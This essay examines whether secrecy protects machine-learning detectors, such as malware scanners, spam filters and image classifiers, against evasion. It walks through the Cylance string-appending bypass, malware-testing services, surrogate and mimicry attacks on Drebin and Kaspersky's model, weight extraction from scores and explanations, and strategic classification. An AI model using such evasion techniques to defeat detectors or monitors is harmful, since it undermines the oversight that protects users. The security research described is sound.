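Airport security had the same weakness. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a system called CAPS to decide which passengers to search more closely. It compared data about each passenger with a secret profile and selected those with the highest threat scores on each flight, plus a few at random. The government kept the details secret, arguing that criminals could otherwise defeat the system easily.

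In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a university course on law and ethics, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that secrecy could not protect the profile used to select airline passengers for searches, because passengers know when they are searched. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights and see which of them the system never picked, without learning anything in the profile.

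Suppose that an airport can search 8 percent of passengers closely. If it chooses them all at random, any attacker has an 8 percent chance of a close search. If it uses the profile to choose 6 percent and picks the other 2 percent at random, a person whom the profile never flags has only a 2 percent chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search catches 75 percent of attackers and the ordinary check 25 percent. The random system then catches

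0.08 × 75 + 0.92 × 25 = 29 percent,

while the system with the profile catches

0.02 × 75 + 0.98 × 25 = 26 percent.

In their simulation, the profile did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged trips before attacking. After six trips, the threat score was useless. Making the profile more accurate hardly changed this.

They chose the catch rates behind the three-point difference arbitrarily, and had to invent the distribution of scores because the real one was confidential. They also assumed that the profile stays the same for long periods, that the group has varied enough members, and that the trips themselves arouse no suspicion. But the argument that a visible verdict undermines a secret profile does not depend on the exact figures. It also shows that an attacker doesn't have to alter anything. A spammer can write a hundred different messages, send each to a test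 mailbox and keep the ones that arrive, much as the terrorist group keeps the members whom nobody stops.

### Taking the product apart

If a detector runs on customers' machines, an attacker can study the software itself. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber did this with Cylance, an antivirus product whose neural network judged whether a program was malicious. Cylance had not disclosed which features the network used or how much each counted. The researchers recovered some of the features from the product and found that it relied too heavily on a particular set of text strings. Adding those strings to a malicious file, without rewriting the program, often made the product treat the file as harmless.

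Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. According to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, the reported success rate was about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, while Cylance found 50 percent in its own tests. The center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way. Once experts had worked out the weakness, attackers needed almost no expertise to use it.

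BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied Skylight's claim that the method was a "universal bypass". It said that the method got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances and that the product had other defences, such as controls on scripts and memory. The company added tamper checks to the software that extracts the features, made the model detect when some features count for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It corrected its cloud scoring first and updated the software on customers' machines over the following days.

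The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for other attacks, and that Skylight's method of recovering features would probably work on other companies' products. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy of Skylight said that a proper repair would mean choosing different features and retraining the model. Ashkenazy still saw some use in secrecy after defeating it, and thought that Cylance would also want to make the product harder to reverse-engineer.

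Few criminals have the skill to repeat Skylight's work, but the rest can use whatever such researchers publish. Outsiders also extracted NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model, from the company's operating system.

### Where criminals test their malware

Court and police records show that many malware authors make do with detectors' verdicts on their files. Legitimate scanning services let people check a file against many antivirus products, but they share information about the files with antivirus companies, which can then blocklist them. Criminals therefore pay for private services. Scan4you, which ran from at least 2009 until 2016, promised not to share information about its customers' files and had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer used it to test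 the malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer. The developer of Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you into the malware toolkit so that users could check their files without visiting the website.

AVCheck was another such service. US, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut it down in May 2025, along with several related sites that disguised malware. Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest such services in the world. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade and paid $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests they wanted. The FBI linked one of the related sites to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations. Red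 Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a man suspected of running AVCheck.

Police and prosecutors have reasons to stress the importance of a service they have just closed, and they don't say how many rounds of testing a typical program went through or how many changes were guesses. But the service's number of customers and years in business are good evidence that attackers will pay to learn whether a file will get past a detector. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found. A criminal can disguise a program by guesswork, pay for a verdict and try again, without training a surrogate or calculating a gradient.

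The services also mean that fewer attackers have to succeed on the first try. If the victim uses a commercial scanner, an attacker who cannot query the victim's copy can test the malware on another one. Scan4you's customers cared especially about the products that protected large retailers, banks and government agencies. The attacker may still not know the victim's settings or other defences.

### How far query limits restore secrecy

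Many deployed models are much harder to reach than a scanner that anyone can buy. Facebook's check for scripts, for example, also blocks repeated queries over a short time. If an account looks suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, a later layer may allow it fewer actions. Academic attacks seldom face such obstacles. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from four leading security conferences, only 20 percent included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

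A limit on queries makes learning slower and more expensive. If the maker of the toy detector allows each account 50 inputs a day, the 1,000 queries take one account 20 days. An attacker with 20 accounts can still finish in a day, so the limit adds roughly the cost of 20 accounts to the attack. A limit works better if new accounts are expensive or the detector changes during those 20 days. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter still helps after the filter is retrained. Much of it may well help, since different models tend to share errors.

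A maker can also look for suspicious patterns. Towards the end of each search in the toy example, the attacker sends a series of inputs that differ only slightly in one feature, which ordinary users seldom do. A detector that judges each input separately cannot detect this pattern, but one that stores earlier queries might. Quiring and colleagues borrowed defences of this kind from watermarking and found that these could effectively hinder the extraction of decision trees, a simple type of model. Such patterns are harder to detect in spam, because newsletters and receipts also arrive as thousands of nearly identical messages, so a strict rule would produce false positives. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts and mix them with ordinary mail.

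Neither measure hinders guessing or the use of a surrogate trained on the attacker's own data. A maker also cannot count the queries that an attacker runs on a copy of the product disconnected from the maker's servers. Moving the model to those servers would let the maker count queries and replace the model for everyone at once, but customers would have to send the maker their files, or features taken from them, and would need another defence when offline.

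## How much more does an attacker gain from knowing the features and decision logic?

Attackers can evade detectors that nobody has described to them, so secrecy can make evasion harder but can't prevent it. To measure how much harder, researchers need to attack the same detector several times and vary only what the attacker knows, because a different detector may be easier to fool for other reasons. The kind of knowledge also matters. An attacker may know the features but not the parameters, or may know neither and still see a score for every input they submit.

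### Two changes to an Android app

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked Drebin, a detector that examines Android apps on the phone without running them. Drebin's features are yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages or whether its code contains a particular web address. Each feature has a weight, and Drebin adds up the weights of the features an app has. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the detector on 30,000 apps and gave the simulated attacker a different 30,000 from the same collection. They set the threshold so that Drebin flagged 1 percent of harmless apps.

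The attacker with the least knowledge runs the malware through a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code, which developers normally use to stop others from copying their work. The "mimicry" attacker knows the features and has a collection of apps, and estimates each weight from how often the feature occurs:

ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malware) − p(xₖ = 1 | harmless).

If 40 percent of malicious apps and 5 percent of harmless ones contain a call, the attacker estimates its weight as the difference, 0.35, and removes that call early. A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the learning method and trains a surrogate on the same apps to get better estimates. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses the real weights. All three start by changing the features with the largest estimated or real weights.

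With perfect knowledge, the attacker needed to change only two features to cut Drebin's detection rate to 60 percent. The scrambling tool, used without any knowledge of the detector, rewrote far more of each app, but detection stayed at or above 90 percent under all seven settings. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the tool on a different malware collection and the tool was not designed to hide malware.

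Mimicry was less effective than the attacks that used more knowledge. But after enough changes, the malicious apps had almost the same features as harmless ones, and Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two satisfactorily. So an attacker who knows the features but not the weights can still evade Drebin, and the main difference is that they have to change more of the app. The extra changes make evasion harder, because the attacker can't remove a permission that the malware needs, and a careless edit to the code can make Android shut the app down.

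How much an attacker gains from knowing the weights depends on how the maker trained the detector. Demontis and colleagues built a second version that capped the size of every weight, so no single feature could count for much. On average, the most damaging single change lowered the original detector's score by about 2.5 and the capped version's by 0.5. To bring detection down to 60 percent, the attacker with perfect knowledge had to change fifteen features in the capped version, instead of two in the original. If all the weights were the same size, a list of them would tell the attacker only which features to add and which to remove. The capped version caught slightly less malware when nobody was attacking it, but its protection doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret.

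### Hidden parameters at an antivirus company

The antivirus company Kaspersky ran a similar comparison on a neural network it built to resemble the one in its product. It trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and chose a threshold at which the network flagged one harmless file in 100,000. At that threshold it caught about 60 percent of malware. The attack could add material to a file but not remove any.

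An attacker with the network's parameters evaded detection with about 89 percent of the malicious files it had previously caught. Kaspersky then assumed that the network ran on its own servers while the code that calculates the features ran on customers' computers, a common arrangement in the industry. The attacker could extract that code and scan any file with the product, but could not see the parameters. Kaspersky's researchers gathered a large new collection of files, labelled them with the product's verdicts and trained surrogates with different architectures. Altered files that fooled a surrogate fooled the original network about as often as in the first attack, and sometimes more often. The only disadvantage Kaspersky found was that the attack needed more steps.

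An attacker who has the parameters can always ignore them and train a surrogate, so full knowledge can't be a handicap. If an attack that used less information did better, then Kaspersky's first attack did not make the best use of the parameters, and 89 percent understates what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

In this test, hiding the parameters hardly affected how often the attack worked. It did make the attack more work, mainly because the attacker had to collect files and get verdicts on them. Kaspersky does not give the number of scans. The extra steps probably mattered less, since they run on the attacker's own computer. In *AI under Attack*, two Kaspersky researchers, Chistyakov and Andreev, had recommended keeping models on the vendor's servers, where an intruder cannot study them at leisure. They expected that anyone who tried to evade such a model through repeated small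 changes would need a lot of time and be easy to notice. That may be true of someone who submits a thousand versions of one malicious program, but an attacker who is training a surrogate can scan a varied collection of files, which looks more like normal use.

The test does not show whether hiding the features helps. Kaspersky judged that the hardest kind of system to attack is one where customers send whole files to the company and the features stay on its servers, but it did not try attacking one. It notes that privacy law and the volume of traffic usually rule out this arrangement. Its attacks adjusted the numbers that describe a file, within limits meant to keep them realistic, without doing all the work of building a matching program. They also targeted a single network, whereas the product has other layers.

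Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would let any malicious file evade detection. It averaged the material that its successful attacks had added and put the result into all the malicious files. Only 17 percent of them evaded detection, and using a set of several such averages raised this to no more than 25 to 30 percent. With Cylance, one fixed set of strings had worked on at least half of the files. The same kind of leak can therefore do much more harm to one detector than to another. A criminal without much skill could reuse the same strings against Cylance, but would have to repeat the calculation for each file to do well against Kaspersky's network.

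Kaspersky describes a defence that would stop this attack even if the attacker knew everything. In a monotonic network, the maker restricts the weights so that adding material to a file cannot lower its score. An attacker who can only add material therefore gains nothing by doing so.

Kaspersky's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* nonetheless advises "extreme care" in disclosing how a model was trained and built, but it deals with a different threat. The attacker sends fake spam that resembles a rival company's email so that the filter learns to hold back the rival's real messages. This attacker has to know how Kaspersky collects its training data, but someone who only wants to evade the filter often doesn't.

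### Knowing only that a defence exists

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what an attacker gains from a much smaller disclosure, namely whether a model's maker has defended it, for example by training it on altered images. The attacker cannot query the model. Instead, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate model, uses it to prepare an altered image, and submits that image once.

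The researchers collected 190 image classifiers and dropped nine that did not work with all of their attacks. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some classifiers sort small pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and others sort larger pictures into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). Each of the nine published attacks could change a pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range on CIFAR-10 and half that on ImageNet. The table gives the average share of images that the targets misclassified. Its defended surrogate is the one with middling resistance to attack.

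| Dataset and target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, an undefended surrogate produced an error rate 49 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 25 points higher on ImageNet than the most successful defended surrogate. Against defended targets, even the least successful defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, but only by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

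The effect of the surrogate varied between attacks around these averages. One of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM, added 3.4 points of error to the defended CIFAR-10 models when it used an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points when it used a defended one. Another, LGV, trains the surrogate further before using it, which may undo the surrogate's defences. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, it caused a 98 percent error rate with a matching surrogate and 92 percent with the moderately defended one. Keeping the defence status secret therefore gives an undefended model almost no protection against LGV.

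Fenaux and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 models with ten surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks. An attacker therefore needs to know that a defence exists, but not how good it is.

To work out what a maker loses by revealing the defence, the researchers compared two games. In the first, attacker and defender choose at the same time, which represents a maker who says nothing. In the second, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The attacker wants as many errors as possible and the defender as few as possible. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are:

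| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A maker who has to reveal the choice should defend the model. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. A maker who says nothing can do slightly better by occasionally using an undefended model, so that the attacker's usual choice is sometimes wrong. If q is the probability of using the undefended model, the attacker's two options are equally good when

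58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 percent. Silence therefore saves the maker 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for every attack on both datasets. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped the attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that makers can benefit from hiding whether they have defended a model, and suspect that the benefit would grow if makers had several defences to choose from. Their results support the first claim, but the benefit appears tiny compared with that of the defence itself. In the example above, an attacker who knows whether the model is defended causes an error rate of 58 percent when it is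 undefended and 36 percent when it is defended.

The second game also requires the maker to reveal the actual choice. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can announce its best probabilities without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret. The maker in the example could publish the 21.5 percent figure and still hold the error rate to 36.07 percent. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, because the policy can be public while the random draw serves as the key.

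A spam filter or malware scanner should probably not copy this strategy, however, because the attacker in the games gets one attempt, whereas a spammer can resend. If an email provider made a fresh draw for each message, ten copies of the same spam would have a 91 percent chance of meeting the undefended model at least once. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to detectors either. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while evading a detector requires the label "harmless". Malware authors also don't have to keep their changes too small to see. And the games leave out false positives, which largely determine what a detector's maker can do.

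The general pattern, that an attack transfers better from a surrogate resembling its target, is more likely to hold for detectors. Earlier studies of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, even against defended models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack using an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points of error, while the best attack using a defended one added 17.2. A maker who published tests of a defended detector only against attackers who wrongly assumed it was undefended would considerably overstate its protection.

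### Contests that hid their models

A series of malware-evasion contests began with open detectors and then moved to hidden ones. In 2019, contestants received the code and parameters of three detectors and had to alter 50 malicious files so that they evaded the detectors and still worked (Elastic, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*). They could test their files on their own computers as often as they liked. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil reports that it was the second to get all 50 files past all three detectors (UFPR, 2020).

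The next year, Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the contest and hid two of the three models. Contestants saw only verdicts, and Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) warned that the number of queries would affect the ranking. About 60 people registered, but only five got a working file past at least one detector, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. The Brazilian team won with all 150 possible successes from 741 queries, or about 15 per file. The runner-up had 47 successes from 162 queries. CUJO AI first named a different winner, then found that a bug had let in files that no longer worked.

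The winning team's first method got far more files past the open model than past either hidden one, but the contest cannot show how much of that gap came from secrecy. The hidden models also had different designs, which contestants had built specifically to resist attack. PEberus, the hidden model that won the prize for the best defence, combined several kinds of classifier with a defence that tracked earlier submissions, as its makers, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, explain in *Against All Odds* (2020). Nobody attacked PEberus with access to its code, or the open model without access to its code.

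The winning team's results show more clearly how knowing a detector helped. One of the hidden detectors was the team's own entry, which they knew completely. They also knew the open model from the previous year, but they knew nothing about PEberus. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that their first method, left over from 2019, got 36 of the 50 files past the open model, eight past their own and none past PEberus. Knowing a detector thoroughly did not guarantee easy success, but it did tell them which features to work on next, and that was enough to beat their own model. Against PEberus they had to guess from the verdicts and test their guesses, which took more work but also succeeded with every file.

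After the 2019 contest, the team had also installed that year's open detectors in its own testing system, where it could try out files without using any of the queries that the organisers counted. Public detectors can therefore make attacks on private ones harder to notice as well as easier. The attacker still has to adapt, however. When Ceschin and colleagues ran 594 files from 2019 that had evaded the earlier detectors through their new one, it caught 89 percent of them.

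They then tried to repair their detector by adding those 594 files to its training data. The retrained version caught all of the team's new evasive files, but it also flagged 78.5 percent of harmless Windows programs. As with mimicry against Drebin, the altered malware was too similar to ordinary software for the detector to tell them apart using its features. Hiding the parameters cannot solve that problem, because an attacker can imitate harmless software without knowing the parameters.

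CUJO AI also ran ten of the contest's original files through a large set of commercial scanners, which on average detected 79 percent of them. Detection fell to 62 percent for the winning team's versions, which the team had tailored to the contest's models, and to 53 percent when CUJO AI packed the originals with a common archive program. Ten files are a small sample, but against these scanners, tailoring files to other detectors reduced detection less than packing them, which required no knowledge of any detector.

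Later contests kept their models hidden. In the 2021 phishing contest, the Kaspersky team planned to build copies of the detectors, but then noticed that the leader had already achieved the highest possible score with 343 queries. Testing the full set of pages once took 70 queries, so that was equivalent to fewer than five rounds. Training a good copy would have required submitting many pages, so copying made little sense in a contest that rewarded using few queries.

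### Scores and explanations

A live score can reveal the parameters even if the maker keeps them secret. If the linear detector with 100 features returns its exact score, the attacker can submit one input, change a single feature by one unit and submit it again. The difference between the two scores is that feature's weight. Repeating this for each other feature gives the attacker all 100 weights after 101 queries, whereas the halving method needed about 1,000 verdicts to estimate their relative sizes.

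The gain is even greater for yes-or-no features like Drebin's. An attacker who sees only verdicts has no known fast way to find out whether such a feature can ever affect the outcome, but one who sees exact scores can find out by switching it on and off once. Neural networks are harder to copy because a feature's effect depends on the others, but an attacker can still see from the scores which changes help. A maker can reveal less by rounding the scores or returning only verdicts. But Kaspersky's surrogates worked well with verdicts alone, so withholding the scores does not stop an attacker who has many files to scan.

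Explanations shown to users can reveal the same information more directly. Drebin explains a verdict by listing the features that contributed most to it. In a linear detector with yes-or-no features, a feature that is present contributes exactly its weight. A list of the five largest contributions, with their sizes, therefore reveals five weights, and an attacker can collect more by submitting different apps. Explanations for harmless apps also show which features make an app look innocent. Even without the sizes, an attacker can use the list to choose which features to change first. Similarly, if a text detector highlighted the most suspicious sentences, a writer would know which ones to reword.

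Explanations of neural networks often show how sensitive the score is to each part of the input. The attacker with full access in Kaspersky's malware test used this kind of information to choose each change. For its spam filter, Kaspersky produced such explanations by hiding parts of an email's header one at a time and recording how the model's confidence changed. This method doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so anyone who can submit altered emails and see the scores could do the same. Adding such an explanation therefore reveals little more if the maker already shows exact scores, but much more if it shows only verdicts.

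The harm also depends on how evenly the detector spreads its weights. Drebin had 10,000 features, so each held 0.01 percent of the total weight on average. In the original version, the feature that the fully informed attacker changed most often held 0.25 percent, or 25 times the average. In the version with capped weights, the most frequently changed feature held 0.04 percent, or four times the average. Naming the most important features would therefore help an attacker much less against the capped version, but an honest developer would also learn less from its explanations about why it had flagged their app.

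## Can secrecy make a detector less accurate?

Hiding how a detector works may achieve little against attackers, but it seldom harms the detector. Most people subject to classifiers are not attackers, though, and secrecy can make the results less accurate for them. A shop wants its newsletter to reach its customers, and a loan applicant wants the bank to see that they can repay. They can adapt to a classifier if they know which features it uses, but if they have to guess, they may adapt wrongly or not at all, and the classifier may reject people it should accept.

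Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this situation. People change their features at a cost in order to pass, and the designer sets the rule expecting them to. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the designer publishes a rule f. Passing is worth 1 to a person and failing is worth −1. If c(x, u) is the cost of changing features x into u, a person who starts with x chooses

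Δ_f(x) = the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u).

Passing is worth 2 more than failing, so people change their features only if they would otherwise fail and can pass by spending at most 2. A bank that foresees this can demand more than it needs, because good applicants will change their features to meet the higher requirement.

In the standard model, everyone knows the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when the rule is secret and people try to work it out. This is common with credit scores. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring system.

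### The price of opacity

Let f be the real rule and f̂ (read "f-hat") the rule that people believe in. Write err(f, f̂) for the share of people whom f judges wrongly when they adapt to f̂. The price of opacity is then

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the error rate under secrecy minus the error rate when everyone knows the rule. If it is positive, secrecy makes the classifier less accurate.

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and, unlike a spam score, a high score counts in a person's favour. Those with 5 or more deserve to pass. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points without becoming more deserving. The maker sets the threshold at 7 and publishes it. Everyone between 5 and 7 moves up to 7 and passes, and nobody below 5 can reach it, so the rule makes no errors.

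Now suppose the maker keeps the cutoff of 7 secret and people believe it is 6.5. Those between 4.5 and 6.5 move up to 6.5 and fail. Those between 6.5 and 7 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The rule wrongly rejects everyone between 5 and 7, or 20 percent of the population, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. The same 20 percent would have failed if people had believed 6.99, because they do only as much as they think they need to. If people guess too high and believe 7.5, the rule wrongly rejects fewer of them, because only those between 5 and 5.5 give up.

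Secrecy can also make a detector more accurate. Suppose the maker sets the threshold at 5 without allowing for people who raise their scores. If the threshold is public, everyone between 3 and 5 raises their score to 5 and passes without deserving to, an error rate of 20 percent. If it is secret and people believe it is 4.5, those between 2.5 and 4.5 raise their scores to 4.5 and fail. Nobody else changes their score, so only people who started at 5 or more pass, and there are no errors.

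| Real threshold | What people believe | Who passes (original score) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 (public) | 5 and above | 0% |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7 and above | 20% |
| 7 | 7.5 | 5.5 and above | 5% |
| 5 | 5 (public) | 3 and above | 20% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 and above | 0% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 and above | 15% |

The secret threshold of 5 can be as accurate as the public threshold of 7, and deserving people don't have to raise their scores to meet it. But it is this accurate only while everyone guesses too low. Once people learn the real number, a fifth of the decisions are wrong. The public threshold doesn't carry this risk because people already know it.

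A maker who knew how people would guess the secret threshold could adjust it to compensate. If people always guess half a point too low, a secret threshold of 5 produces no errors, and if they always guess half a point too high, a threshold of 6.5 produces none. If the maker gets the direction wrong, either choice produces 15 percent errors. Ghalme and colleagues prove more generally that a designer who knows how people's beliefs depend on the rule can learn a good secret rule from data, much as with a public one. They consider such knowledge unrealistic, since a maker who keeps the rule secret usually can't tell how people will react.

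### When the price is positive

Every change that secrecy makes in the table is from a pass to a failure. Ghalme and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model. Anyone who knows the rule, and for whom passing is worth the effort, will pass, so a mistaken belief about the rule can make people fail but never helps them pass. The price of opacity is therefore the share of the population who fail because of secrecy and deserve to pass, minus the share who fail because of it and don't.

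Their main theorem, which follows from this, is that secrecy reduces accuracy whenever the group whose outcome it changes is more than twice as large as the public rule's error rate. The undeserving members of that group would have passed under the public rule, so they are already among its errors. If the whole group is more than twice as large as those errors, most of its members must be deserving. With the threshold at 7, the group is 20 percent of the population and the public rule makes no errors, so the condition holds. With the threshold at 5, both figures are 20 percent, so the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so secrecy can reduce accuracy even when the condition fails.

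The group can be large even if people estimate the rule very well, because many of them may need to move to the exact spot where the real rule and the believed one differ. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population whose scores followed a bell curve and half of whom deserved to pass. Each person estimated the threshold from a sample of other people's scores and results. The estimates were already close to perfect with about 30 examples, but the price of opacity levelled off at around 30 percentage points, even as the samples grew to 4,096. In a related simulation with a single feature, the price of opacity was about 35 points in roughly half of the runs and zero in the rest, as expected if people guess slightly too low half the time. With two or more features, almost every run had a price of opacity. But for a different population, a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, it stayed well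 below zero however many examples people saw.

They also used 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. The classifiers used six features that applicants can influence, such as their number of credit inquiries and how much of their card limit they use. A simple classifier was 84 percent accurate when applicants didn't change their features. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which allows for gaming, did about as well when applicants knew the rule and adapted to it. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 points lower, and even with 4,096 examples it was about 4 points lower. With 128 examples, some applicants changed their features in seemingly random directions. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough.

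The researchers also let simulated applicants learn from their actual contacts on the website. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused.

This experiment used real features but simulated reactions, and it counted a request as "deserving" if Prosper had given it a good risk grade, whether or not the borrower repaid. The lender also hid a rule that was designed for people who know it. Ghalme and colleagues call such a lender optimistic. Their results are strong evidence against hiding such a rule, but weaker evidence against secrecy in general, because a lender that meant to keep its rule secret could choose a different one.

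### Publishing part of the rule

Makers can also choose something between full disclosure and silence. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider a maker who announces several possible rules and truthfully says that one of them is in force. They assume that people change their features only if the change will get them past every rule on the list. For any given real rule, a longer list therefore never makes it easier for deserving people to be sure of passing. At the extreme, a maker could list a rule and its opposite. Nobody can satisfy both, so nobody would change anything, including deserving people who need to change their features to pass.

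Hiding only the threshold has a limited effect. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, suppose the real threshold is 6 and the maker announces that it lies between 6 and 7. Cautious people aim for 7, so everyone who started with 5 or more passes, as with a public threshold of 7. The only difference is that people who started between 6 and 7 now raise their scores when they would have passed anyway.

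A maker can gain more by hiding which qualities count. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's example, an employer announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Applicants who are good at both don't need to prepare, while those good at only one must study the other and may decide it isn't worth the effort. The interview therefore discourages people who lack either skill, even though it tests only one. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that this kind of partial disclosure can make a classifier more accurate than the best rule of the same type would be if nobody changed in response to it.

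This depends on people preparing for the worst case. An applicant with only one interview might do that, but a spammer doesn't need to, because they can write a version of a message for each possible rule and send them all.

### Rules that change over time

Makers also revise their rules after mistakes, and people often know the old ones. For example, universities may publish last year's cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a series of applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The most recent of these has the most weight, and each older rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

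Shao and colleagues compare how many mistakes a maker can be forced to make, in the worst case, when its rule is hidden and when it is public. In some conditions, hiding the rule multiplies this number by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In others, hiding the rule multiplies it by k_in, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical. For example, k_in is 20 if up to 20 kinds of applicant can end up with the same application. Shao and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two factors.

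The γ factor arises because people with long memories respond slowly to a new rule, so the maker can't quickly correct a mistake. The k_in factor reflects how much the maker can learn from a rejection. When the rule is public, people who can't pass don't change their features, so the maker sees their true ones. People acting on outdated information may change their features and still fail, and the maker can't tell which of up to 20 starting profiles they had. Publishing the rule therefore gives the maker cleaner data for improving it.

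These results are about worst cases, so they are little help in estimating how many extra mistakes a typical lender would make. They also depend on the assumptions that a perfect rule exists and that the maker doesn't choose rules at random.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found that hiding a randomly chosen rule can make a detector less accurate. In their model, an adversary decides who applies next, and the applicant changes their features to pass. The maker draws each rule at random from a set with known probabilities. In one construction, where applicants see only the probabilities and some have 20 free changes available, the maker gets at least half of the decisions wrong on average, although a single fixed rule would have got at most 5 percent wrong. If the maker instead reveals the rule it has drawn after the adversary has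 chosen the applicant but before the applicant responds, its average number of extra mistakes per decision, compared with the best fixed rule, shrinks towards zero.

Hiding which rule was drawn from an adversary helps the maker, because the adversary can't pick the applicant whom that rule would misjudge, but hiding it from applicants hurts because the maker can no longer steer what they do. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the interests that the maker and applicants partly share. The maker and a deserving applicant both want the applicant to pass, while an adversary wants the maker to fail.

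Two of their algorithms also accept everyone at randomly chosen moments. People then have no reason to change their features, so the maker can see their true ones. This might be acceptable now and then for a website that ranks sellers, but a malware scanner that let every file through, even briefly, could seriously harm its customers.

### When gaming does harm

When people change their features, the decision they deserve often changes too. For example, someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score usually becomes a safer borrower. The models discussed so far leave out this effect. Two pairs of law professors disagree about how often people's responses to a published rule do harm.

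In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) argue that gaming will often make a classifier less accurate. They describe four gaming strategies: avoiding being judged, changing one's conduct, reporting false information, and flooding the system with misleading cases. Designers can respond by revealing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, or relying on things people find hard to change.

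Bambauer and Zarsky's most detailed example is a set of American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways. Officers looked for drivers with a single key on the keyring, bags from fast-food restaurants and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can tell its drivers to clean the car and carry more keys, or pay a petrol station to give free air fresheners to all its customers. Police can't easily keep such a list secret, because American law requires them to explain the grounds for their suspicion. They also note that large drug rings know better than innocent travellers where police tend to stop cars, because the rings' drivers have been stopped before. Secrecy can therefore keep a rule from people who would use it honestly while repeat offenders learn it by experience.

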